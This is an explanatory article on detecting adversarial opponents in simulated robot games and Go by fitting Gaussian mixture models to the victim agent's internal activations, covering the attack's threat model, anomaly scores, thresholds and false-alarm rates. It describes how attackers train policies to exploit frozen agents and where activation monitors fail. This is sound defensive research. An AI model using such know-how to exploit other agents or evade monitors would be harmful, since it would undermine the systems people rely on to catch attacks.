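# Detecting adversarial opponents from a game-playing agent's internal activations

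## What is an adversarial opponent, and why might the victim's own network reveal it?

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that an attacker has trained to beat one particular player, the victim. The victim is typically a computer agent that learned the game through reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions, collected rewards, and shifted towards the actions that earned more. The attacker's agent, called the adversary, often plays very badly by ordinary standards but wins by leading the victim into mistakes.

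Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, demonstrated the attack on simulated robots and found that activity inside the victim's neural network differed from its activity during normal play. Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023), in *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours*, used that activity as the input to a detector. Most of the direct evidence on whether a victim's network reveals an adversarial opponent comes from these two studies, which use the same family of games.

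### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. Here the attacker controls only the victim's opponent. It cannot add noise to the victim's sensors or edit the victim's inputs. It can only move the opponent's body, which the victim observes as it would any other opponent's. Gleave and colleagues compare this to driving, where another motorist can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only by doing something physically possible on the road.

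Formally, the contest is a two-player Markov game. At each timestep the game is in some state *s*, the adversary picks an action *a*, the victim picks an action *v*, and a transition rule *T* gives the probabilities of the next state. The victim chooses *v* according to its policy π, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The important assumption is that π stays fixed during play. An opponent that keeps learning is a moving target, whereas a fixed one behaves, from the attacker's side, like part of the physics. The attacker can therefore fold the victim into the transition rule:

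T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), where v is drawn from π(· | s)

This leaves a one-player game, called a Markov decision process, in which the attacker looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards over an episode. This is the standard reinforcement learning problem, so standard algorithms apply unchanged. They learn by repeatedly playing an episode and adjusting the policy based on who won. The attacker therefore only needs to be able to play against the victim as often as it likes, which is called black-box access. It doesn't need a formula for T′ or access to the victim's weights (the numbers that training has set inside its network).

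The assumption that a victim never changes fits some real systems. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the model gives an attacker time to search for a weakness. It also helps a defender, because a frozen network keeps responding to a given input in the same way, and retraining does not make a record of its normal activity outdated.

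The search took little compute. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as its victim, and a training run took about eight hours on four processor cores.

### The games and their victims

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built the games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and released the trained agents that later served as victims. Gleave and colleagues used four of these games:

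- *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout between two humanoid robots. The victim kicks and its opponent keeps goal.
- *You Shall Not Pass* starts with two humanoids facing each other. The victim runs for a finish line, and its opponent, the blocker, wins if the runner does not get there.
- *Sumo Humans* puts two humanoids in a round arena, where a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.
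- *Sumo Ants* has the same rules with four-legged bodies.

Each agent receives a list of numbers instead of camera images. The list contains the positions, velocities and contact forces of the agent's own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. An opponent that doesn't touch the victim can influence it only through the opponent's joint positions, which make up 24 of the numbers in *Sumo Humans* and 15 in *Sumo Ants*.

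The victims learned by self-play, in which two agents improve by competing with each other. Bansal and colleagues found that training against the newest version of the opponent let one side pull ahead early and stay ahead, so they drew each opponent at random from older saved versions. The blockers in *You Shall Not Pass* learned to raise their hands, and the runners eventually learned to duck. Self-play of this kind aims, loosely, at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, but in practice it only approximates one. Gleave (2020) observes in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that a victim that had reached an equilibrium would not be exploitable.

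Under the original rewards, a blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and nothing if it had fallen, so ordinary blockers had a strong reason to stay upright. The adversaries trained on a simpler reward, positive for a win and negative for anything else, so nothing discouraged them from lying down.

### A blocker that never stands up

The runner in *You Shall Not Pass* loses 47% of episodes against the normal blocker and 86% against the adversary, even though the adversary never stands up. The adversary drops into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner falls over without the two touching. Gleave remarks that such policies do not look like challenging opponents to humans.

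The runner fails against particular body positions that the attacker found by optimisation, not against any strange opponent. A blocker that took random actions and another that exerted no force, and so collapsed, each won less than 1% of episodes, which shows that the runner can cope with a body on the floor. The attack also depends on the victim observing the adversary's position. When Gleave and colleagues replaced that position with a fixed value in the victim's observations, a change they call masking, the runner nearly always won.

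The 86% figure is the clearest result, but it is for a single trained runner, and other results are more mixed. In *Kick and Defend*, the random and lifeless goalkeepers already won 30% to 50% of the time. In *Sumo Humans*, where falling over means defeat, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of episodes, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less than normal opponents did. The attack did poorly in *Sumo Ants*. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that an adversary with fewer joint positions to vary has fewer ways to confuse its victim.

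Strong players can have this weakness too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversaries won more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo plays above human level, yet human amateurs beat them. The attacker had slightly more access under this threat model, because it could run the victim's network on any board position it chose, but it still had no access to the weights.

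Training the victim against the adversary only partly solves the problem. After such retraining, the original *You Shall Not Pass* adversary won about 10% of episodes, but Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and obtained a new adversary that beat it by tripping it up. In Go, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes an adversary that won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo had a very large search budget for each move. KataGo's developer had been adding adversarial positions to its training. If retraining leaves gaps, a defender would want a warning when an opponent is exploiting one.

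### What the network's activity could reveal

The victim's policy is a neural network, which turns an observation into an action through a series of layers. For the runner in *You Shall Not Pass* the computation has roughly this form:

h₁ = φ(W₁o + b₁)

h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂)

average action = W₃h₂ + b₃

Here *o* is the observation, the *W*s and *b*s are the weights, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The network then draws the action from a Gaussian distribution centered on that average. Each entry of h₁ and h₂ is the output of one unit, called its activation. The weights stay fixed throughout an episode, while the activations change with every observation. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of two 64-unit layers and joined them into one vector of 128 numbers per timestep. In *Kick and Defend* and the sumo games, the networks also keep a memory of earlier timesteps, so the action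 depends on more than the current observation.

When the runner falls without contact, its weights have not changed and nothing has pushed it. The blocker can cause the fall only through its joint positions, which enter *o* and then affect h₁, h₂ and the action in turn. It follows from the equations that if the blocker's posture changed what the runner did, it must also have changed h₂.

An adversarial opponent does not necessarily produce unusual activations. It might in principle steer the victim's network into an ordinary state at the wrong moment, such as the state that normally accompanies ducking under a raised arm, when no arm is raised. Each activation vector would then resemble thousands from normal play, and a monitor that examined them one at a time would not detect the attack.

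There is some reason, though not proof, to expect the victim's activations to reveal an adversarial opponent. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to find easy exploits and train the victim to resist them. Training therefore corrects blunders in common situations, and those that remain are more likely to occur in situations the victim rarely met. Training has done little to shape the network's response to these rare situations, so its activations may be off-distribution, meaning improbable under a statistical model fitted to activations from normal play. The robot experiments fit this expectation, as the victim's activations were less probable against adversaries than against any other opponent compared. In Go, Wang and colleagues compared an exploitable position with one that differed by a single stone. They found strong differences in a few channels of one layer but little difference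 in the layer before it. This is a clue to where the vulnerability lies, but they did not build a detector from it.

### Alarms, errors and three kinds of opponent

A detector converts activations into an anomaly score, a number that rises as the activations become less probable. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a set of tests for detectors of this general type, requires one score per timestep, with larger values meaning stronger evidence that something is wrong. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The alarm is useful only if the agent then switches to a fallback, a different behaviour such as handing over control or reverting to a safer controller. Caulfield Curley and colleagues used masking as their fallback, which makes the kicker act as if the goalkeeper had never left its starting position.

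Whether an alarm is correct depends on which of three kinds of opponent the victim faces. A normal opponent was trained to play the game and is the kind the victim met in training, like the blocker with raised hands. An adversary follows a policy trained to beat this victim. An unfamiliar harmless opponent was not trained to exploit the victim and did not contribute to the detector's data. It might be a blocker from a separate training run, or one that flails at random.

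An opponent is called "harmless" because of where it came from, so the victim can still lose to it. The random goalkeeper won a fair share of its episodes, though nobody designed it to beat the victim. Bansal and colleagues also found that agents trained for a very long time could become too specialised to their training opponents and do worse against opponents from another run.

The following counts are invented, to show how the usual measures work.

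| Opponent | Episodes | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Unfamiliar harmless | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Adversary | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The detection rate is the share of episodes against adversaries in which the detector raises an alarm, here 90%. The false alarm rate is the same share for episodes against harmless opponents, and it depends on which harmless opponents the tester includes. It is 2% with only normal opponents, 40% with only unfamiliar ones, and 21% (42 of 200 episodes) with both. The detector and its threshold are the same in all three cases.

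Both rates also depend on the threshold, since a higher one produces fewer false alarms but more missed adversaries. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*). An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

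Suppose three episodes against adversaries score 9, 7 and 4, and three against normal opponents score 5, 3 and 2. The adversary has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the comparison group is three unfamiliar harmless opponents with scores of 8, 6 and 3, the adversary has the higher score in only six pairs, and the AUROC drops to 0.67 even though the adversaries' scores are the same.

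Telling adversaries from unfamiliar harmless opponents is the hard part of the problem, for a mathematical reason. Paplhám and colleagues restate the classical result that the best possible score for separating two populations is the ratio of their probability densities, which is how likely an observation is under one population divided by how likely it is under the other. For the runner, the ideal score would compare how probable its activations are against adversaries with how probable they are against harmless opponents of every kind. A detector fitted only to normal play estimates just one part of that comparison, how probable the activations are against normal opponents. Its score rises whenever the activations are rare in normal play, whether the blocker is on the ground by design or because it fell over.

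## How does a Gaussian mixture turn activations into an alarm?

A Gaussian mixture model is a probability density made by adding several Gaussian distributions. A defender can fit one to a victim's activations from normal play and use it to compute an anomaly score for each new activation vector. Gleave and colleagues fitted such a mixture to find out why their adversaries won, but they only compared probabilities and did not build an alarm. To build one, a defender must also choose a threshold and a way to combine the scores from a whole episode.

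### The density and the score

The defender starts by letting the frozen victim play many episodes against normal opponents and storing its activation vector at every timestep. Write *x* for one such vector and *d* for its length, which is 128 for the robot victims. A mixture with K components has the density

p(x) = w₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

The weights *w* are positive and add up to 1. Each component has a mean μ, which is a typical activation vector, and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every unit and the covariance of every pair of units. The density of a single component is

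N(x; μ, Σ) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−M(x)/2)

M(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The determinant |Σ| grows with the volume the component covers. M(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far *x* lies from the mean relative to the component's spread. In one dimension, it is the square of the number of standard deviations between *x* and the mean.

The anomaly score is A(x) = −log p(x), using the natural logarithm. With one component, this equals M(x)/2 plus a constant, so the score and the Mahalanobis distance rank vectors identically. With several well-separated components, the one that fits *x* best usually accounts for nearly all the density. The score is then close to M(x)/2 for that component, plus a constant that depends on its weight and volume.

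The covariances matter because units often rise and fall together. Suppose two units each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The vectors (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are the same ordinary distance from the mean. M is about 2.4 for the first and 45 for the second, because these two units rarely move this far in opposite directions in normal play. A model that ignored the correlation would give 4.5 for both.

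### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that in normal play, one unit's activation stays near −2 during one phase of a movement and near 2 during another. A Gaussian mixture can describe this with two equally weighted components that have means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5.

An activation of 2.3 lies 0.6 standard deviations from the right-hand mean, so its density is ½ × 0.798 × exp(−0.18) ≈ 0.333 and its log-density is about −1.1. An activation of 0 lies four standard deviations from both means, so its density is 0.798 × exp(−8) ≈ 0.00027 and its log-density is about −8.2.

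| Activation | Log-density, two components | Log-density, single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| 0 | −8.2 | −1.6 |

Under the mixture, 0 is more than 1,200 times less probable than 2.3. A single Gaussian fitted to the same data has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.06, so 0 is its most probable value, although the unit almost never takes it.

How often real activations look like this is an empirical question. *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) hypothesizes that a network layer's activations need not follow a Gaussian distribution, and replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible density. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler method for agents that play Atari video games. They fitted one Gaussian for each action, using activations from the last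 layer before the output, and scored a new vector by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest Gaussian. This works when the agent picks from a short list of actions, because the chosen action identifies which Gaussian a vector belongs to. The simulated robots have continuous actions, which provide no such labels, so the fitting procedure has to find the groups itself.

### Fitting the mixture

The usual procedure is expectation-maximisation, which repeats two steps. The first step computes, for every recorded vector xᵢ and every component k, the share of the vector to credit to that component:

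rᵢₖ = w_k N(xᵢ; μ_k, Σ_k) / p(xᵢ)

The second step recomputes each component, using these shares as partial memberships. Its new weight is its average share, its new mean is the average of the vectors weighted by their shares, and its new covariance uses the same weighting.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the procedure starts from poor guesses, with means at −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. It assigns 0.98 of a recorded value of 2 to the right-hand component and splits a value of 0 equally between the two. Recomputing the means from these shares moves them from ±1 to about ±1.9 in one round.

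According to *Gaussian mixture models*, a page in the manual for the scikit-learn software library, the procedure always converges, but only to a local optimum. Different starting guesses can give different mixtures, so it makes sense to try several and keep the mixture that makes the recorded data most probable. Also according to the manual, the procedure can diverge towards infinite likelihood when there are too few points per component. A component can shrink around a single recorded vector, which raises the density there without limit but doesn't help describe normal play.

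### Choosing the number of components

A larger mixture can always fit the recorded data at least as well as a smaller one, so choosing the number of components requires a separate test. One test is the mixture's average log-density on normal play held out from fitting. This average rises while extra components capture real structure and falls once they start to fit chance patterns in the data used for fitting.

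The other common test is the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which charges the model for its size:

BIC = P ln n − 2 ln L

Here P is the number of free parameters, n is the number of recorded vectors and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower values are better. Gleave and colleagues compared models with between 5 and 80 components using both tests. In most cases, 20 components with full covariance matrices scored best.

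The similarity between consecutive timesteps can mislead both BIC and the held-out test. According to the scikit-learn documentation, BIC is guaranteed to recover the true number of components only with a lot of data drawn independently from an actual mixture of Gaussians. Activation vectors from neighbouring timesteps are closer to copies of each other than to independent draws. If every vector in a recording appeared ten times, the log-likelihood would be ten times as large, but the penalty per parameter would rise only by ln 10, about 2.3, so BIC tends to favour a mixture that is too large. The held-out test has a similar bias if the defender sets aside timesteps at random, because most of them will have a near-duplicate in the fitting data.

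Setting aside whole episodes solves the second problem. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested detectors on agents in six simulated environments and kept four separate sets of normal episodes for each agent: 30 for fitting, 20 for measuring how normal scores change over an episode, 20 for setting the threshold and 20 for testing.

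### Too many parameters for the data

A mixture of K full-covariance components in d dimensions has K − 1 free parameters for the weights, Kd for the means and Kd(d + 1)/2 for the covariances. With 20 components and 128 dimensions, that is 19 + 2,560 + 165,120, or about 167,700.

Gleave and colleagues recorded 20,000 timesteps against each opponent, so the procedure must estimate each component's 8,256 covariance entries from about 1,000 vectors on average. Because the vectors overlap in what they reveal, they provide less information than 1,000 independent vectors would. A full Gaussian mixture cannot be fitted without extra restrictions once the number of observations falls below the number of dimensions, according to *Simultaneous model-based clustering and visualization in the Fisher discriminative subspace* (2011).

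Overfitting here tends to produce false alarms. With limited data, the estimated covariance is too narrow in some directions purely by chance. The Mahalanobis distance divides by those variances, so a new vector that strays a little in one of these directions gets a large score. For a single Gaussian in 128 dimensions, the true covariance gives normal vectors an average M of 128. If the defender estimates the mean and covariance from *n* independent vectors, the average for a new normal vector is

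(1 + 1/n) × d(n − 1)/(n − d − 2)

This is about 147 when n is 1,000 and 366 when n is 200. The average on the fitting data stays near 128 in both cases, so a defender who checked only that data would see nothing wrong and then get false alarms in the next normal episode.

Several methods reduce the number of parameters. The counts below are for 20 components, and the last row excludes the projection's own parameters.

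| Model | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Full covariance for each component, 128 dimensions | 167,699 |
| One full covariance shared by all components | 10,835 |
| Diagonal covariance for each component | 5,139 |
| Full covariance for each component after reduction to 50 dimensions | 26,519 |

A diagonal covariance keeps each unit's variance and sets the covariances between units to zero within each component. In the earlier example, this model could not distinguish (1.5, 1.5) from (1.5, −1.5). *Parsimonious Gaussian mixture models with piecewise-constant eigenvalue profiles* (2025) cautions that a shared covariance may still leave too many parameters in high dimensions, while a diagonal one may remove too many.

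Dimension reduction usually relies on principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the recorded vectors vary most and discards the rest. Zhang and colleagues used it to reduce each activation vector to 50 numbers. A detector may therefore lose a direction in which normal activations hardly vary, even though an adversary that pushed the network in that direction would stand out clearly.

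Shrinkage keeps all the dimensions but pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag et al.) uses a basic version that adds a small constant λ to every variance, replacing Σ with Σ + λI. Suppose the estimated variance in some direction is 0.0001. A deviation of 0.05 then adds 25 to M, but with λ = 0.01 it adds only about 0.25. This prevents a false alarm if the variance was underestimated by chance, but it hides a strong signal if activations really do vary that little in that direction during normal play.

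Zhang and colleagues found that the way the covariance is estimated can greatly affect accuracy. They compared ordinary estimates with a robust version, which uses only the subset of vectors that forms the tightest cloud. In one test, the detector for the game *Breakout* received an equal mix of normal frames and frames from another game, *Asterix*. It classified 50.4% of them correctly with the ordinary estimate, about the same as guessing, and 90.6% with the robust one. With the ordinary estimates, leaving out the correlations often reduced accuracy only slightly. Against small adversarial changes to *Breakout* images, accuracy was 86.8% with a diagonal covariance, which omits the correlations, and 88.3% with a full one. These tests altered or replaced the agent's images and involved no adversarial opponents, so they don't measure how well the method would catch one.

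### Setting the threshold

To interpret an anomaly score, the defender needs to know what scores normal play produces. A density in 128 dimensions can be any positive number, and measuring the activations in different units would shift every score by the same amount.

The simplest way to set the threshold is to score normal episodes that were not used for fitting and take a high quantile of their scores. With the 99th percentile as the threshold, 1% of normal timesteps score above it. In the one-dimensional example, this threshold is about 4.2, the score of an activation 1.29 away from the nearer mean. The detector accepts an activation of 2.3, which scores 1.1, and flags an activation of 0, which scores 8.2.

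If the activations are Gaussian and the defender knows their mean and covariance exactly, M follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold from this distribution, which in 50 dimensions puts the 5% cut-off at about 67.5. Both of their detectors were meant to flag 5% of normal states, but their results suggest that this way of setting the threshold is unreliable. In the racing game *Enduro*, the robust detector scored the same 95.9% accuracy in five of six tests, each with equal numbers of normal and abnormal states. The most likely explanation is that it caught every abnormal state and wrongly flagged about 8% of the normal ones. The ordinary detector reached 99.4% in two of the tests, so it flagged at most 1.2% of the normal states.

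Held-out quantiles did better in experiments by Mittag and colleagues. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and almost every detector then flagged close to 5% of timesteps in new normal episodes. The threshold should carry over here because the new episodes came from the same agent under the same conditions.

A very cautious threshold can also delay alarms. In OOD-RL-Bench, one detector used the highest score from its held-out normal data as the threshold. It was the best of eight detectors at ranking anomalies, but its average delay before an alarm was 272 steps out of a possible 334, counting episodes without an alarm as 334.

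### From timesteps to episodes

The mixture scores each activation vector separately and ignores their order. But an adversary influences the victim over many timesteps, so combining evidence across them can help a defender.

First, it helps to correct for drift, because normal scores can rise or fall as an episode goes on. A runner's activations shortly after the start may be more predictable than those near the finish line. Mittag and colleagues measure the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of normal scores at each timestep, and rescale new scores by them. Applied to the mixture's score, this gives

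z(t) = (A(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

A running mean then averages the last L rescaled scores, or all the scores so far if there are fewer than L. Mittag and colleagues use L = 20, and found that this ranked anomalies better than single scores did but added a few steps' delay. If the scores were independent, averaging 20 of them would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of √20, about 4.5, so a sustained rise too small to notice in one score would stand out. The benefit is much smaller when scores are correlated. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, averaging 20 cuts the standard deviation by only about a quarter.

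Other rules count how many recent scores pass the threshold. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes an alarm that monitors the inside of a robot's control network and requires three consecutive frames above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues classified a whole stretch of play as abnormal if the detector flagged half of its states.

A cumulative sum has no fixed window. It adds up the amount by which each score exceeds its normal level, and never falls below zero:

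g(t) = max(0, g(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

The slack k makes the total shrink during normal play. With k = 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, if the rescaled score rises to 1 and stays there, the total grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 5 after ten steps. A single spike of 4 adds only 3.5, which shrinks to zero over the next seven steps if the score returns to 0. The method is therefore suited to detecting an opponent that disturbs the victim slightly but persistently, and can miss one that needs only a moment to make the victim fall.

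### How false alarms build up within an episode

A false alarm rate that sounds low for one timestep can be very high for an episode. If each of 200 independent timesteps has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole episode at 1%, the defender would need a per-step rate of about 1 in 20,000. Only about one score in a held-out recording of 20,000 normal timesteps would exceed a threshold that strict, so the defender could hardly estimate where to set it.

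When scores are correlated between timesteps, the expected number of false alarms in the episode is still two, but they come in runs, so more episodes have none. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives the standard approximation for long sequences whose statistics stay constant over time. The chance of no score above a high threshold is about exp(−θτ), where τ is the expected number of such scores and θ, the extremal index, is between 0 and 1. The book interprets 1/θ as the average length of a run. With τ = 2 and runs averaging five steps, θ is 0.2 and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33%. With runs averaging 20 steps, it is about 10%.

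Runs also weaken the rule that requires three consecutive high scores. If timesteps were independent, the rule would cut the episode's false alarm rate from 87% to about 0.02%. If each high score instead has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the average run is again five steps long. Most runs then last at least three steps, so the rule only reduces the rate from about 33% to about 23%.

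A defender can avoid modelling the correlation between timesteps in an episode by treating each episode as one observation. The defender takes the highest score from each held-out normal episode and sets the threshold at a quantile of these maxima. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the 90% quantile, which aims for a false alarm in about one in ten normal episodes, however strongly the timesteps depend on each other. Mittag and colleagues also set the threshold for one of their cumulative-sum detectors from the maximum in each normal episode.

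The threshold can also follow the drift in normal scores. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) sets it to the average normal score at each timestep plus a margin chosen to control false alarms over the whole episode. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that a threshold that treats timesteps independently raises more false alarms than one of this kind.

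These episode-level methods set thresholds with conformal prediction, which can guarantee a maximum false alarm rate without assuming Gaussian scores. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 held-out episodes, and 1% requires at least 99. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new episode and the held-out ones could swap places without changing the probabilities. Another episode against the same normal opponent can meet this condition, but one against an unfamiliar harmless opponent generally doesn't, so the guaranteed rate doesn't apply to it.

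## Do adversaries push the victim's activations off-distribution?

Gleave and colleagues found that, in simulated robot games, a victim's activations were on average less probable against its adversary than against any other opponent they compared. But the activations were nearly as improbable against opponents that played randomly and, in *Sumo Humans*, against ordinary wrestlers from other training runs.

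### The recordings and the model

Gleave and colleagues already knew from masking that adversaries win through what the victim observes. They ran this experiment to learn why those observations lead to mistakes. An early version of their paper mentions detection only as a possibility, suggesting that the density model might detect an attack and that the victim could then switch to a conservative policy.

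For each game, they recorded one victim's activations over 20,000 timesteps against each of several opponents, including a normal opponent, an opponent taking random actions, and the adversary. They also used normal opponents from other training runs where these had been released. The adversary was the best of five they had trained against that victim from different random starting points.

The 128 numbers in each activation vector came only from the network's feed-forward layers, so they leave out the memory cells in the networks for *Kick and Defend* and the sumo games.

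Gleave and colleagues then fitted a Gaussian mixture with 20 components and full covariances to the victim's activations during play against one normal opponent, and held out other data from the same pairing for validation. In *Kick and Defend* and *You Shall Not Pass*, this opponent had trained alongside the victim. In *Sumo Humans*, where both players have the same role, it was a copy of the victim. The validation data are the benchmark for how probable the victim's activations are when the opponent has not changed.

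### How the opponents ranked

The table gives the order of the average likelihoods in the three humanoid games.

| Opponent | *Kick and Defend* | *You Shall Not Pass* | *Sumo Humans* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same normal opponent, held-out data | Highest | Highest | Highest |
| Normal opponents from other runs | Almost as high | None available | As low as random play |
| Random actions | Slightly above the adversary | Slightly above the adversary | Slightly above the adversary |
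| Adversary | Lowest | Lowest | Lowest |

The *Kick and Defend* result is encouraging for detection. The mixture was fitted to the kicker's activations against only one goalkeeper, yet it gave almost the same likelihood to activations against two others as against the first. A mixture overfitted to the first goalkeeper would have given the others a much lower likelihood. However, the test covered only one kicker and two new goalkeepers. It could not be repeated in *You Shall Not Pass*, which has only one trained pair of agents and therefore no second normal blocker.

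In *Sumo Humans*, by contrast, normal wrestlers from other runs made the victim's activations as improbable as random play did. In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said that the released wrestlers had quite different win rates against each other, which suggests they did not all fight the same way. The choice of baseline may also have contributed, since a victim that fights a copy of itself sees only one style. In this environment, a detector built from this mixture with a threshold low enough to catch random play would probably also flag many normal wrestlers.

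Accounts differ on how much more probable the victim's activations were against random play than against the adversary. The published paper describes random play as "only slightly more probable", while Gleave told Filan in an interview that it was "much more likely". Both descriptions could fit the same data because the comparison uses logarithms. If two average log-likelihoods differ by 5, which can look small on a chart, the typical densities differ by a factor of about 150. Where the two accounts conflict, the paper is more reliable, since Gleave also said that someone else had run these experiments.

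### What the averages leave out

An alarm has to judge a single timestep or episode, and a difference between averages does not show how often it would be right. Suppose that normal activations follow a single Gaussian in 128 dimensions, and that the defender knows its mean and covariance exactly. The log-densities of individual normal vectors then have a standard deviation of 8. Suppose also that the log-densities against an adversary vary just as much but are lower on average. The AUROC for single timesteps depends on the gap:

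| Gap between average log-densities | AUROC for single timesteps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.96 |

With 20,000 independent timesteps, the 95% confidence interval around each average would be about ±0.11. A chart of averages with error bars would therefore show a clear difference even for the first row, where the detector is barely better than guessing.

An average can also hide a strong signal in a few timesteps. A gap of 5 could come from one timestep in ten scoring 50 lower while the rest look normal. Single timesteps would then be hard to classify, but a detector that used each episode's lowest score could do very well.

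Gleave and colleagues plotted 95% confidence intervals for the average against one particular adversary. These intervals do not measure how much the result would change with a different adversary, and the density comparison used only the most successful of the five adversaries for each victim. Neighbouring timesteps are also similar, so intervals that treated them as independent would be too narrow.

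Gleave and colleagues set no alarm threshold and reported no detection rate, false alarm rate or AUROC. They did not need these to explain the attack, but without them the experiment cannot show how well a detector would work.

### Unusual activations and the victim's mistakes

The runner in *You Shall Not Pass* almost always beats the random blocker, even though that blocker makes the runner's activations nearly as improbable as the adversary does. Gleave and colleagues therefore concluded that off-distribution activations alone do not explain why the adversaries win.

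Gleave told Filan that the adversary might also be exploiting a cue the victim normally relies on. A kicker might learn that the direction a goalkeeper faces predicts which way it will dive, and adjust its step accordingly. An adversarial goalkeeper could then exaggerate that cue by putting its limbs in a strange position, until the kicker's normally useful response was large enough to throw it off balance. Gleave called this his best guess and said he didn't think anyone understood the mechanism well yet.

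Retraining gives some indirect support. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the adversary alone, it lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. When they trained it against both, it resisted the adversary, but the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. They suggest that the original runner may rely on features that help against normal opponents but are easy to manipulate. A runner that stopped using those features would play somewhat worse against normal opponents.

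The likelihoods are not enough to test this explanation. If Gleave is right, a few units might take much larger values than usual. But a vector can also be improbable because many units take ordinary values in an unusual combination, as in the earlier example of two correlated units. The mixture reduces all 128 activations to one likelihood, which can be equally low in both cases.

It is also unclear how much of the unusual activity comes before the victim's mistake. The network receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of the victim's own joints, as well as the positions of the opponent's joints. Once a runner starts to fall, its own body produces unusual observations, so the fall may cause some of the improbable activations. This cannot explain the whole effect, because the runner rarely fails against the random blocker and its activations are still improbable. But it could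 explain why they are even less probable against the adversary.

A defender needs to know whether the victim's activations shift before it loses its balance or only afterward, when an alarm would be of little use. One way to find out would be to compare activations across opponents using only the timesteps before the victim starts to fall. Gleave and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

In Go, Wang and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for one of their attacks. Their adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Without search, KataGo lost 247 of 250 games this way and won the other three. Near the end of the game, KataGo's evaluation of the position was badly wrong, while the adversary's was accurate. Wang and colleagues conjecture that these games were very different from KataGo's self-play games. Their conjecture is about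 board positions, but a density model fitted to KataGo's activations could help test it.

### The t-SNE plots

Gleave and colleagues also drew the activations with t-SNE, a method that van der Maaten and Hinton proposed in 2008 for displaying high-dimensional data on a flat map. For each vector xᵢ, t-SNE converts its distances to the other vectors into a set of weights that add up to 1:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

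The sum runs over every vector except xᵢ. Close neighbours get large weights and distant vectors get almost none. The method sets the width σᵢ separately for each vector so that all vectors have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity. The method then computes weights in a similar way for points on the map and moves the points until the two sets of weights match as closely as possible.

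The plots used 5,000 timesteps against each opponent and a perplexity of 250. For one of the *Kick and Defend* victims, the points for the adversary, the random goalkeeper and the normal goalkeeper form clearly separate groups. The adversary's points are the most widely scattered, followed by the random goalkeeper's. Gleave and colleagues also report a clear separation between adversaries and normal opponents for their other victims.

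Those other victims include the two *Sumo Humans* wrestlers against which the adversary did worse than normal opponents did. A visible separation is therefore not a sign that the adversary has found an effective exploit, and may only mean that a kneeling opponent looks different from a fighting one.

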